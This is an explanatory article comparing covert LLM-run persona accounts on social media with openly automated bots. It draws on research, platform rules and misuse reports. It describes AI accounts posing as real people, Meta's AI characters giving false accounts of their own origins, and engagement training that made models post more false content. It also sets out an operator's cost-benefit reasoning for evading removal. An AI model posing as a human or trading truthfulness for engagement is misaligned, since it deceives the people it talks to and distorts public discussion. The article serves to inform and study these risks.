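# AI accounts that pose as people on social media, compared with earlier, openly automated bots

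## What earlier bots were, and what has changed

A social bot is a social media account where software produces some or all of the posts, replies, likes or follows. Such accounts are nearly as old as the large platforms. Some post weather forecasts or delete comments that break a forum's rules, while others pad a politician's follower count or repeat the same advertisement thousands of times. In the 2020s operators also became able to connect an account to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to write and converse from large amounts of text. The account can then hold conversations under the name of an invented person.

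Social bots can be open or covert. An open bot is labelled as automated or has a name and behaviour that make this plain. A covert bot poses as an ordinary human account, whatever technology runs it. An AI persona account is a covert bot whose operator uses generative AI to produce the profile and posts, and presents them as those of a particular person. Platforms mostly use the term "inauthentic accounts" for accounts that misrepresent who or what runs them. These include fake accounts that people run by hand, so a company's count of inauthentic accounts cannot be read as a count of bots.

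Studies of how many covert bots get caught use two measures. The detection rate is the share of all hidden bots in a set of accounts that a person, program or platform identifies. The removal rate is the share of a known set of fake accounts that is gone after a stated time. Detection rates mean little without the number of false positives, or human accounts mistaken for bots, because a program that flagged every account would have a perfect detection rate.

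Researchers disagree on whether deception belongs in the definition of a bot. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) collected eighteen definitions from academic papers published between 2016 and 2024. Several require a bot to imitate humans, and one reads simply "malicious automated agents". Ng and Carley instead define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and breaks relationships with other users. They leave out purpose because the same software can serve good and bad ends. Their broader definition is better suited to comparing open and covert accounts, since a definition that requires deception excludes open bots.

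### How software runs an account

A program usually accesses a social media platform through its application programming interface, or API, rather than the screen and buttons a person uses. Allem (2023) describes an API as a software "middleman" that lets two applications communicate. The developer registers with the platform and receives a token, a string of characters that works roughly like a password. The program sends the token with each request, for example to fetch the newest posts or publish text, and the platform carries out the request. Social Media Today, reporting on Twitter in 2023, listed scheduling tools, analysis services and bot accounts among the things that depended on this access.

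*Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows* (Roddel, 2025) describes how WikiTextBot, a simple bot on the discussion site Reddit, works. The program receives every new Reddit post through the API and checks it for a link to Wikipedia. If it finds one, it replies with the linked article's summary; otherwise, it does nothing. All of the informative text comes from Wikipedia. Under this rule, a user who wrote back to dispute the summary would get no answer unless their reply contained another Wikipedia link.

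The code of autowikibot, a similar Reddit bot, is public on GitHub and shows how openly such an account could present itself as automated. Before replying, the program checks whether it or another named bot has already answered the post. It then adds a footer to its reply with two links, one to a page of frequently asked questions and one that lets the person it answered delete the reply. The footer also includes a notice that the reply will be removed if its score falls to −1 or lower.

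Roddel uses "reflexive" for bots that post content in this way and "supervisory" for bots that enforce a community's rules, for instance by deleting posts. Both kinds affected how people on Reddit interacted, although neither pretended to be a person.

Software can also run an account without using the API for everything. When someone clicks a button on a website, the browser sends the platform a request, and a program can record that request and send copies of it. *The Socialbot Network*, a 2011 study of Facebook by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, used this method to send friend requests, which platforms' APIs often did not support. The requests looked as if they came from a browser. An operator who avoids the API can also avoid the disclosure rules and prices that apply to it.

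### Open and covert bots before language models

Some early bots also posed as people, and they existed alongside openly automated ones for more than a decade. In 2011 Boshmaf and colleagues already distinguished "self-declared" bots, such as Twitter accounts that posted weather forecasts, from stealthy ones designed to pass as human. They reported that stealthy bots were offered on the black market for as much as $29 each.

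The openly automated bots were mostly feeds, helpers and moderators. One Twitter account, @everyword, posted the words of the English language, one every half hour, from 2007 to 2014. Ng and Carley mention @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information during the pandemic, and bots that helped authorities and volunteers find people after a disaster by gathering their needs and locations. Nobody had reason to mistake these accounts for a neighbour or a fellow voter, and most of their operators would have gained nothing if someone had.

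Covert bots had other uses. Fake followers made an account look popular, spambots repeated advertisements and links, and political amplifiers reposted one side's messages in bulk. Ng and Carley cite research on the 2011 Arab uprisings, when bots inflated politicians' follower counts and flooded news streams to disrupt dissidents' efforts. Boshmaf and colleagues point to an earlier case, the 2010 US midterm elections, in which operators used Twitter bots for smears and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

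These accounts could rarely hold a conversation. Ng and Carley compared bots with humans in about five billion tweets from roughly 200 million users, collected around seven events that included the 2019 Canadian and 2020 US elections. Bots relied on features that are easy to automate, such as hashtags and positive words. Humans were more likely to do things that require following a dialogue, such as replying within a thread. On average, about 20% of the users were bots, rising to 43% around the US elections.

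Ng and Carley did not know which accounts were automated, a problem that affects much of the research on bots. They sorted users with a classifier called BotHunter, so the differences they found are between accounts that BotHunter scored as bots and accounts that it scored as human. A covert bot that replied convincingly would have been more likely to be scored as human. The comparison is therefore good evidence about ordinary bots in those years and weaker evidence about the best-disguised ones.

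### An early test on Facebook

Boshmaf and colleagues avoided that problem by building the bots themselves. They created 102 Facebook accounts, 49 with male profiles and 53 with female, and ran them for eight weeks from a single machine. A central program, which they called the botmaster, sent the accounts instructions. Each account posted random quotations and snippets from a quotations website. The accounts first befriended one another, since a profile with no friends looks suspicious, and later dropped these connections.

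The accounts then sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users over two days. Each account was limited to 25 requests a day to avoid triggering Facebook's CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated use. Of these users, 976 (19.3%) accepted. Requests from female profiles were accepted more often than those from male ones, at 22.3% against 15.9%. Over the next six weeks, the accounts sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted. Of these, 54.6% accepted, and the rate reached about 80% among users who had many friends in common with the bot. In total, the accounts sent 8,570 requests and gained 3,055 friends by the paper's count, although the figures for the two phases add up to 2,897.

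The new friendships also gave the bots access to personal data. Email addresses were visible on 2.4% of the befriended profiles before the experiment and on 71.8% afterwards.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts (about 20%) over eight weeks. Boshmaf and colleagues traced these blocks to users who had flagged the accounts as spam, and saw no sign that Facebook's automated defences had detected a coordinated operation. In a pilot with 15 accounts that neither befriended one another nor posted updates, Facebook had blocked 93%. A little ordinary-looking activity therefore seems to have greatly helped the accounts avoid being blocked, although the pilot was small and may have differed in other ways, such as the pace of requests.

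The study shows that an account could pass as a person without language skill. A photograph, some random quotations and a few mutual friends were enough for thousands of people to accept a stranger's friend request. The study does not show that they would still have believed the account was a person after talking to it. Accepting a request takes one click and commits the user to little. Some people also accept almost anyone; in the first phase, users with more friends were more likely to accept.

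### Labels and the price of access

For most of this period, only custom separated open bots from covert ones. Twitter changed that in part with a label for automated accounts, which it began testing in September 2021 and opened to all automated accounts on 17 February 2022. The Next Web's *You’ll now be able to identify Twitter bot accounts by a label* (2022) reported the launch and noted that the scheme depended largely on developers choosing to take part. The label appears under the account's name and links it to the human-run account that manages it. Twitter is now X, and X's *About automated account labels* now describes the label and the link as requirements of its automation rules. X's *Developer Agreement* adds that an automated account using the API must state in its profile that it is a bot and name its operator.

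A labelling rule works well for operators who do not want to deceive, but those who do can leave the label off, which makes their accounts look slightly more human than they would without the rule.

The cost of running an open bot rose over the same years. Until about 2010 Twitter's API was free and almost unrestricted, according to Heise's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*, and the company tightened access in stages after that. On 2 February 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later (Gizmodo, 2023). It partly retreated after public protest. Its March price list kept a free tier that could post up to 1,500 tweets a month but not read any, and set the next tier at $100 a month (Gizmodo, *Twitter Details How Much Money API Access Will Cost Now*).

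So only some open bots lost free access in 2023. A bot on @everyword's schedule of 48 posts a day, which didn't need to read anything, would just have fitted within the free limit. A bot like WikiTextBot, which has to read posts before answering them, would have had to pay. X closed the remaining free tier in February 2026, when it moved developers to charges based on use and kept free access only for apps that serve the public good (Roboin, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026).

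In the same month, X restricted automated replies. A bot can now reply through the API only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted it, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, presented the change as part of "Operation Kill the bots". The change was aimed at the spam that programs had been posting under other people's tweets, but it would also stop a bot like WikiTextBot from working on X, because that bot replies to people who have not asked it anything. None of these measures directly affects a program that operates an ordinary account through a browser. The bots they restrict most are those that use the official API.

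### AI accounts that say they are AI

Some bots built on language models have also been openly automated. In September 2023 Meta launched profiles for 28 AI characters on its platforms Facebook and Instagram, including a detective, a golf partner and a robot named Bob (Meta, 2023). Well-known people lent their faces to some of them. Meta managed the public profiles and marked AI-generated pictures with a watermark and a hashtag, while its models wrote the replies to private messages. The accounts carried the label "AI managed by Meta" (Engadget, *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*).

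The profiles attracted little notice until the turn of 2025, when Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president, told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". Users looked for such accounts, found the old ones and mistook them for the start of the new plan. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reported that the profiles were more than a year old, that users had almost universally ignored them, and that none had posted since April 2024. But their chat function still worked, and journalists began to use it.

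Two of Meta's AI characters gave conflicting accounts of themselves. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) recounts an exchange between the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah and Liv, a character with the profile of a Black queer mother. Liv replied that no Black people had worked on its creation. With a white friend of Attiah's, it had claimed to be Italian American. Morrow (2025), writing for CNN, questioned another character, "Grandpa Brian", which first gave itself a biography based on real people and later called that biography entirely fictional. Meta said the accounts were part of an early experiment and that it was removing them because a bug kept users from blocking them.

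Neither character's account of its own origins is evidence about Meta. A language model produces plausible text about its makers whether or not it has any information about them, and Meta did not respond when Morrow asked whether Brian's story was credible. These accounts disclosed that they were AI but still made false claims about who they were, so users could learn from the label that an account was AI, but not whether its other claims were true. It is unclear why users showed little interest in the profiles. They may have disliked the label, or just the posts, which 404 Media compared to spam.

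Meta kept pursuing the idea, and since July 2024 it has let users in the United States make their own AI characters. The Decoder put the number of resulting profiles in the hundreds of thousands.

X's version, an API for business chatbots that it opened on 27 August 2026, is narrower. Hutchinson (2026), in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*, gives the example of a coffee bar that takes orders by private message, and X also suggests bookings and service updates. X gives each account a name and a handle but no password, so only software holding the right token can act through it. The token lets the bot read posts and exchange private messages, but not post in public. The profile carries an "Automated by @owner" label that points to the business. Such a bot has little opportunity to pass as a member of the public because it talks only in private and under a label, though it may converse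 as fluently as any AI persona account.

### What is new

Automated accounts that both converse fluently and hide what they are are a new development, although concealment itself is old and fluent AI accounts can be open about being automated. An operator who wanted a hidden account to converse convincingly used to need a person to write its replies, which limited the number of such accounts. A language model can write a fresh reply to each message, keep to an invented life story most of the time, and do so on many accounts at once.

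It also makes it easier to pursue engagement, meaning the measured reactions to a post or account, such as views, likes, replies, shares and follows. WikiTextBot followed the same rule whether or not readers liked its summaries, but the operator of an AI persona account can generate many variants of a post and keep the ones that draw a response. An account run this way is engagement-optimised.

Many such personas are commercial or merely odd. Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists fake veterans, faith healers and Viking rockers among the AI-generated figures on Meta's platforms. TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) describes "countless" wholly AI-generated personas on Instagram. Since August 2026, Instagram has demoted those that do not label themselves (Bell, 2026, *Instagram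 will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*).

The comparison below describes typical cases, and real accounts don't always fit them. A person may write some posts and leave the rest to software, and an AI persona account becomes an open bot once its operator labels it clearly.

| | Open bots | Older covert bots | AI persona accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Label, name or plainly mechanical behaviour | None; the profile poses as a human's | None; the profile poses as a particular person's |
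| Source of text | Fixed rules, data feeds or copied summaries; in newer cases an LLM | Copied, recycled or random text, such as the quotations that Boshmaf and colleagues used | An LLM, often with AI-generated pictures |
| Ability to converse | None or very little for rule-based bots; good for LLM chatbots | Rare and brief | Good, across many exchanges |
| Goal | To inform, moderate, entertain or serve customers | To inflate follower counts, spread spam, amplify a political side or collect data | To gain attention and trust, for money or influence |
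| Cost | Free or cheap for many years; on X, pay-per-use charges since 2026 | Up to $29 per ready-made bot in 2011 | Use of a language model and an image generator, plus the accounts themselves |
| Visible traces | Label, named operator, fixed format, explanatory footer | Repeated text, heavy use of hashtags, few replies | Few in any single post; sometimes flawed pictures or an inconsistent life story |

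## How an AI persona account seeks engagement

When an AI persona account seeks engagement, software publishes a post or reply and collects the reactions. A person or program then uses those reactions to choose what to publish next. Operators automate this process to different degrees, and the public record shows less automation than the phrase "engagement-optimised" may suggest.

### The parts of an account

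The operator starts by inventing an identity, with a name, a picture, a life story and usually some opinions. The software sends this description and a record of the account's past posts to the language model with each request, because the model does not retain earlier requests by itself. Without the record, the account might mention two daughters in one post and claim to have no children in a later one.

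The software also has to choose which conversations to join, since an account that replied to everything would soon look automated. The model then writes the reply, and the software later collects its views, likes and responses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes most of these parts in a real operation. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, banned a commercial operator that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook to promote its clients' politics. The operator used Claude to keep the personas consistent, write their replies, and decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. Those decisions followed the clients' political aims. Anthropic does not mention any software that learned from the reactions, so the operator may have used no feedback or had a person handle it.

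### The goal as a formula

The operator's goal can take the form of a formula. Each draft p has a value V:

> V(p) = a·E[views] + b·E[likes] + c·E[replies] − C − r·L

E[views], E[likes] and E[replies] are the numbers of views, likes and replies the draft would get on average. The weights a, b and c are what one view, one like and one reply are worth to the operator. C is the cost of producing the draft, r is the chance that the platform removes the account for posting it, and L is what the operator would then lose. The operator publishes the draft with the highest V, or nothing if V is below zero for every draft. This is an idealisation, and an operator who posts by intuition may make similar choices without calculating anything.

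An invented example shows why the risk of removal matters. Suppose a view is worth 0.01 cent, a like 0.1 cent and a reply 1 cent, and the account is worth $5. A friendly joke would draw 300 views, 4 likes and 1 reply, worth 4.4 cents. An insult would draw 900 views, 6 likes and 8 replies, worth 17.6 cents. Each draft costs 0.1 cent. If the joke carries a 0.1% risk of getting the account removed and the insult a 4% risk, the expected losses are 0.5 cent and 20 cents. The joke is then worth 3.8 cents, and the insult loses 2.5 cents. On a laxer platform where the insult's risk is 1%, the insult is worth 12.5 cents and the operator posts it. So how often a platform removes hidden accounts can affect what they post as well as how many of them there are.

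Expected views depend on how the platform ranks posts, and X ranks them using a similar sum. The feed code that X published in 2026 predicts how likely a user is to take each of 15 actions and combines the predictions into a weighted score, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Likes, replies and reposts raise the score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it.

Ranking weights can heavily favour conversation. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, relayed a reading of the weights that Twitter released in March 2023. A like counted half as much as a retweet, while a reply that the post's author then responded to counted as much as 75 retweets, or 150 likes. Under such weights, an author gains reach by answering everyone who replies, which a language model makes easy.

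### Four meanings of "optimised"

People use "optimised for engagement" to describe quite different practices. In the simplest, a person reads the figures and asks for more of whatever did well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company in Istanbul that used Claude to build dashboards for about 1,000 fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysian politics. The dashboards tracked the likes and views that these accounts generated for each target. Users could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, so the figures measured what the company delivered to clients rather than what real readers enjoyed. The case shows that operators watch such metrics, but it doesn't show that they use them to choose posts, though that is a reasonable guess.

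An operator can also simply ask the model for posts that will be popular. This requires no data about the audience, because the model relies on patterns from its training. An operator in Bangladesh, also in Anthropic's report, wrote a program that requested "hot and aggressive" fabricated news in fixed batches. That news was meant for videos and livestreams rather than persona accounts, but the same kind of request would suit either.

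AI writing may modestly increase engagement even without such a request. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared each person's posts with one another. Each 0.1 increase in a post's detector score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more engagement. Differences in length and use of links accounted for most of this increase. The posts came from ordinary LinkedIn users, who may have used AI for the posts they cared about most, so the writing itself may not be the cause. The study also left out posts under 50 words, which would exclude many of the short replies that a persona account might write.

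Software can also select posts automatically by publishing several versions, measuring the response and keeping the best. Advertisers do this openly. On Facebook, for example, they can select up to five versions of an ad's text, and Meta's system then shows the ones that perform best (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

Training a model on audience response changes how it writes, even when nobody asks for a popular post. Jiang and colleagues at Meta did this with AdLlama, a model that suggests ad texts. Using past ads that differed only in wording, they trained one model to predict which wording drew more clicks, then trained AdLlama to write text that this model scored highly. In a ten-week test in 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, those with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model trained only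 to imitate selected ads. This is good evidence that the method works on real people, though in advertising rather than in posts by a supposed private person.

*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes Walter, a prototype that learns to write social media posts. Krishnan and Evans collected real posts from Bluesky and scored them by reposts, replies and likes, adjusting for how well each author's posts usually did. They rewarded the model when its own post resembled a past success. A post can resemble a popular one and still get little engagement, and they left a comprehensive evaluation to later work.

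For hidden accounts, the public evidence covers prompting models and having people watch engagement figures. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations and does not mention automatic testing of variants or training on audience response in any of them. This is weak evidence that operators don't use these methods, because Anthropic sees what its customers ask of Claude but would not see an operator training a downloaded model on a private machine.

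### "Moloch's Bargain": training a model to win an audience

If operators did train models this way, the posts might become more popular but less truthful. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news.

In the news task, the model read an article and wrote two competing posts about it. Twenty simulated readers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different invented biography, then gave their thoughts on both posts and chose one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. "Rejection fine-tuning" used only the post that most readers preferred. "Text feedback" also trained the model to predict the readers' thoughts. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

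After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained Qwen in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. El and Zou call this a 7.5% boost in engagement, though the comparisons measured which of two posts was chosen, not likes or views. The share of posts with false content, based on a GPT-4o check against the source articles, rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. This is the 188.6% increase reported in the paper's abstract.

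Llama went the other way. Its trained version won 52.4% of comparisons, and its share of false posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

The false content could also be minor, such as an error that a news editor would correct but few people would call a disinformation campaign. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model wrote 80.

The rise in false posts also depends on how the simulated readers are described. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by traits such as age, sex, education and income instead of by a biography. The trained models still won more comparisons, by similar margins, but the average rise in false posts across both models and both methods was 9.2%, down from 71.1%.

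Real people checked only the sales task, not the news posts. They preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less truthful without anyone asking for falsehoods, but not that this usually happens or how large the effect would be on a real platform.

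Simulated audiences are becoming more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from platform logs that covered 2.5 million users and 636 million engagements. It uses a person's history to predict whether they would like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on a new item. These predictions serve as the reward for training another model. An operator with such a tool could test posts without publishing them, though few operators hold logs on that scale. A model trained this way can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

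### Who gains

Operators weight the formula differently. A creator paid by the view cares mostly about views, while a marketer wants views that lead to sales. For a scammer, a million views may be worth less than one reply from someone willing to send money. Political operators often work for clients, who may pay for the appearance of support whether or not anyone changes their mind. These businesses overlap. According to Anthropic, one operator in Kenya used the same template for political tweets and for retail brands.

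Some operators avoid going viral. The operator that Anthropic banned in 2025, for example, promoted moderate views and aimed for steady, long-term engagement. In terms of the formula, it treated its accounts as valuable and kept the risk of removal low.

AI-generated replies cost so little that even small gains make an account worth running. Suppose someone runs 100 accounts, each account posts 40 replies a day, and each reply costs 0.1 cent to generate. The 4,000 replies cost $4 a day, so each account has to bring in 4 cents a day to cover that cost. A person who took a minute per reply would need almost 67 hours to write them.

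That sum excludes the price of the accounts. If each account cost 50 cents (also an invented figure) and lasted 50 days, it would add 1 cent to the daily cost. If the platform removed it after five days, it would add 10 cents a day, two and a half times the cost of the writing. When text is this cheap, the operator's costs depend largely on how long the accounts last.

### Payment by the view on X

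X pays some users for the attention their posts attract. Until September 2026, the rules in X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* required an account to have a paid Premium subscription, at least 500 verified followers and at least 5 million organic impressions (displays of a post on someone's screen) within three months, or about 55,000 a day. Earnings depended partly on how often verified users saw the posts in their home feeds. The 100 small accounts in the example above would probably not have qualified, so the programme gave more reason to build one persona with a large following than many small ones.

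On 16 July 2026 X acted against users who ask for engagement outright. Bier, its head of product, said that anyone who did so three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, would lose their place in the programme and have their account referred to X's policy team for suspension. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Bier as saying that Grok, X's AI system, had become better at catching such posts. X also updated its detection of copied posts, and Bier said it had found 1.5 million stolen posts in that cycle.

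Both measures target behaviour whether or not it is automated, so a human creator can break the rule against begging for replies, and an AI persona can comply with it by never begging. A persona may lose little engagement by not begging. Wu and colleagues found that requests for engagement explained only about 5% of the link between AI writing and engagement in the LinkedIn data. The check for copied posts works against the older habit of recycling text, but a language model can write something new each time.

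X has since replaced the programme. Roo's *X Original Content Rewards Program Guide* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the new programme pays only for posts that meet X's originality standard and requires 500,000 qualifying impressions in 90 days. Views of replies do not count towards this total, according to OpenTweet (2026), a software vendor. If so, an account that only replies to other people can no longer qualify, although replies may still attract followers to an account's own posts.

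### "AI swarms" and synthetic consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) discuss what AI persona accounts could do as a coordinated group, rather than individually or side by side under one operator. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memory, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and human responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

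The danger they stress most is synthetic consensus, a false impression that many independent people agree. People take cues from what others seem to think, and they are often right to. If 50 strangers each report that a restaurant made them ill, that is strong evidence against it, but 50 reports written by one person amount to a single complaint. A swarm could write those 50 reports in different voices and post them on different sites over several weeks. Every statement might even be hard to disprove, because the deception is in how many people seem to be speaking.

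Much of the article is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they list "conditional claims that may materialize", and in an earlier version they expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term. The table compares the five properties with the cases in Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports.

| Property | Observed in deployed operations | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Personas that stayed consistent across platforms; memory files with standing instructions | Agents that stay in a community for long periods and gradually change its culture |
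| Coordination with varied content | One story in versions with opposite slants for different audiences | Thousands of personas that coordinate with little central command |
| Adaptation in real time | Replies that fit other users' posts; dashboards of likes and views | Millions of small tests, with software spreading the winning versions |
| Little human oversight | Partly automatic production, with people setting the aims and sometimes approving the content | Swarms that improve themselves from engagement data |
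| Work across platforms | Common, for example on X and Facebook together | More of the same |

Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview and judged that it still needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign and could not effectively manage a network of personas by itself, hugobowne reports in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start. The finding covers one model and may already be out of date.

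No one has shown that a swarm of AI accounts shifted public opinion. Most of the content Anthropic found in its 2026 cases drew little or no real engagement. However, Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and it can see little of what happens once a campaign is live. Operators who succeeded with other companies' models would not appear in its report.

The forecast partly depends on why earlier campaigns achieved so little. In 2016 the Russian Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter by hand. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues emphasise the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes. But another reason may be that strangers' posts rarely change anyone's vote. If so, producing more of them more cheaply would achieve less than Schroeder and colleagues fear.

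Schroeder and colleagues also propose cutting off operators' income from platforms, for instance by denying revenue to content that swarms spread and by discounting fake engagement when platforms share revenue. This would hurt operators who depend on payments per view but have little effect on those paid by political clients.

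## What open bots did to conversation on Reddit

Forecasts about AI swarms concern accounts that hide what they are. Judging how much the hiding adds to their effect requires knowing how bots affect a community when its members can see that they are bots. The main field study of this is *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities*, by Safadi, Lalor and Berente, who presented a first version at a conference in 2021 and published the full study in MIS Quarterly in 2024. It covers almost 70 million posts in Reddit communities (subreddits) where bot activity grew between 2005 and 2019.

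Lalor's *Helper bots in online communities diminish human interaction* (2025) treats reflexive and supervisory bots separately. Reflexive bots, such as WikiTextBot, are set up by ordinary members and add something to the conversation. Moderators set up supervisory bots, which can delete or edit posts and ban users, and which mostly do work that a person would otherwise do.

### Who replies to whom

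Safadi and colleagues examined the pattern of replies between people, using three measures from research on social exchange. *Network Exchange Patterns in Online Communities* had already used two of them, direct reciprocity and preferential attachment, to describe how online communities sustain themselves.

Direct reciprocity means returning a favour to the person who did it, while generalised reciprocity means passing it on to someone else. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, describe generalised reciprocity as deciding whether to cooperate based on how other people in general have treated you. On Reddit, the favour is a reply. Suppose Ana asks a cooking subreddit why her bread won't rise, and Ben answers. Ana shows direct reciprocity if she later answers a question of Ben's, and generalised reciprocity if she helps Chloe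 with a cake instead.

A community can gain one kind while losing the other. In this invented example, four members write four replies in each case, so counting replies would show no difference.

| | Members talk in pairs | Members talk in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Ana to Ben, Ben to Ana, Chloe to Dev, Dev to Chloe | Ana to Ben, Ben to Chloe, Chloe to Dev, Dev to Ana |
| Replies that the other person returns | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
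| People each member has dealt with | 1 | 2 |

Preferential attachment is the tendency of people who already have many connections to attract most of the new ones. If Ben has answered half the questions in a subreddit, a newcomer is more likely to talk to him than to a less active member, and his lead grows. The network becomes centralised around a few members like him.

### What changed as bots became more active

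As reflexive bots became more active, people interacted with a wider range of people but had fewer back-and-forth exchanges. Direct reciprocity (the pairs in the table) fell, and generalised reciprocity (the ring) rose. As supervisory bots became more active, preferential attachment weakened and the leading members had fewer connections.

Lalor offers a reason for each change. Reflexive bots post things that bring together users who would not otherwise have met, but they also reply where another person might have. Supervisory bots remove much of the need for leading members to work out and enforce a community's norms together. These explanations are plausible, but a record of who replied to whom can't show why people replied less.

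Neither Lalor's article nor Roddel's reports how much back-and-forth discussion declined. In a dataset this large, even a slight decline can be statistically significant, so the finding does not show that conversation collapsed.

The 2021 version also reported that reflexive bots increased the "depth of discourse", which seems to contradict the loss of back-and-forth. Both can be true if depth means the length of a chain of replies, because ten people can each answer the person before them without anyone posting twice. The result may also have changed between the two versions.

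Less central leaders may not be a loss. A subreddit that depends on three moderators is fragile, and newcomers may prefer one without an inner circle. Smith, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Governance Bots on Sense of Virtual Community*, surveyed Reddit users and found that those who thought bots governed well also tended to feel a stronger sense of community. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, a study of 156 subreddits, found that volunteer moderators moderated more posts once bots were helping them, which counts against the idea that bots simply replaced the volunteers. Leaders could still have become less central, because a moderator can remove more posts while talking to fewer people.

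### What else could explain the pattern

Nobody assigned bots to subreddits at random, so something else may have changed the conversations at the same time. The most obvious candidate is growth. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), Reddit first relied on users to monitor one another, and moderation bots spread when this was no longer enough for larger communities. Growth could also reduce direct reciprocity even without bots. If all other members are equally likely to answer Ana's next question, the chance that Ben answers it falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000 as their number grows from 20 to 2,000. Real users don't reply at random, but two strangers are still less likely to talk again in a larger community.

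The 2024 study used a method called panel vector autoregression, which deals with part of this problem. It predicts each measure from earlier values of all the measures. In simplified form, the equation for direct reciprocity is:

> R(i, t) = a·R(i, t−1) + b·B(i, t−1) + f(i) + error

R(i, t) is direct reciprocity in subreddit i during period t, B is bot activity, and f(i) represents the subreddit's constant characteristics. A negative b means that reciprocity tends to fall after bot activity rises, after accounting for how reciprocal the subreddit already was. A matching equation predicts bot activity from earlier reciprocity, so the model can also detect influence in the opposite direction.

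This makes it less likely that the bots arrived in communities where people had already stopped talking. It does not rule out a third cause, such as growth, unless the model measures that cause too. Moderators who expect a rush of newcomers may also install a bot in advance, so the bot could precede a change in conversation without causing it. And because the study chose subreddits where bot activity rose, its results are harder to separate from the effects of other changes across Reddit in those fourteen years.

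*Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) found that where activists had more ties with bots, they had a less dense network of ties with one another. Adjusting for the number of people and how active they were reduced the size of the estimated coefficient by about a third, from −0.63 to −0.42. The remaining association is still substantial, but it comes from a different setting and is also a correlation.

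Experiments support the idea that dealing with bots can change how people treat one another. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told 4,171 participants whether they were interacting with a bot or a person. How their interactions with bots went affected whether participants later cooperated with people. However, choices in a controlled task differ greatly from conversation on Reddit.

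### How people replied to a single bot

Ma and Lalor (2020) looked at one open bot in more detail in *An Empirical Analysis of Human-Bot Interaction on Reddit*. When someone in certain subreddits mentions bobby-b-bot by name, it replies with a random quotation from Robert Baratheon, a king in *Game of Thrones*. It posted 126,329 comments between October 2017 and June 2020, and people replied to 16,124 of them (13%). Because the quotations were random, this study avoids some of the problems of the larger study.

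Ma and Lalor used a program that scores the emotional tone of a comment from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). More positive quotations drew slightly more positive replies. When someone other than the person who summoned the bot replied, the coefficient was 0.039. This means that replacing the most negative possible quotation with the most positive would raise the reply's expected score by about 0.08 on the two-point scale, assuming the comment that summoned the bot was neutral. When the person who summoned the bot replied, the rise would be about 0.17.

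Excluding very common words, 4,527 replies (28%) also shared at least one word with the bot's quotation. After the bot quoted a warning to Ned to be careful, for instance, one user agreed that everyone should be careful when watching season 8. Ma and Lalor found fewer replies (2,728) that shared a word with the human comment that had summoned the bot, excluding the bot's name. Some users treated a random quotation as a real answer and continued the conversation.

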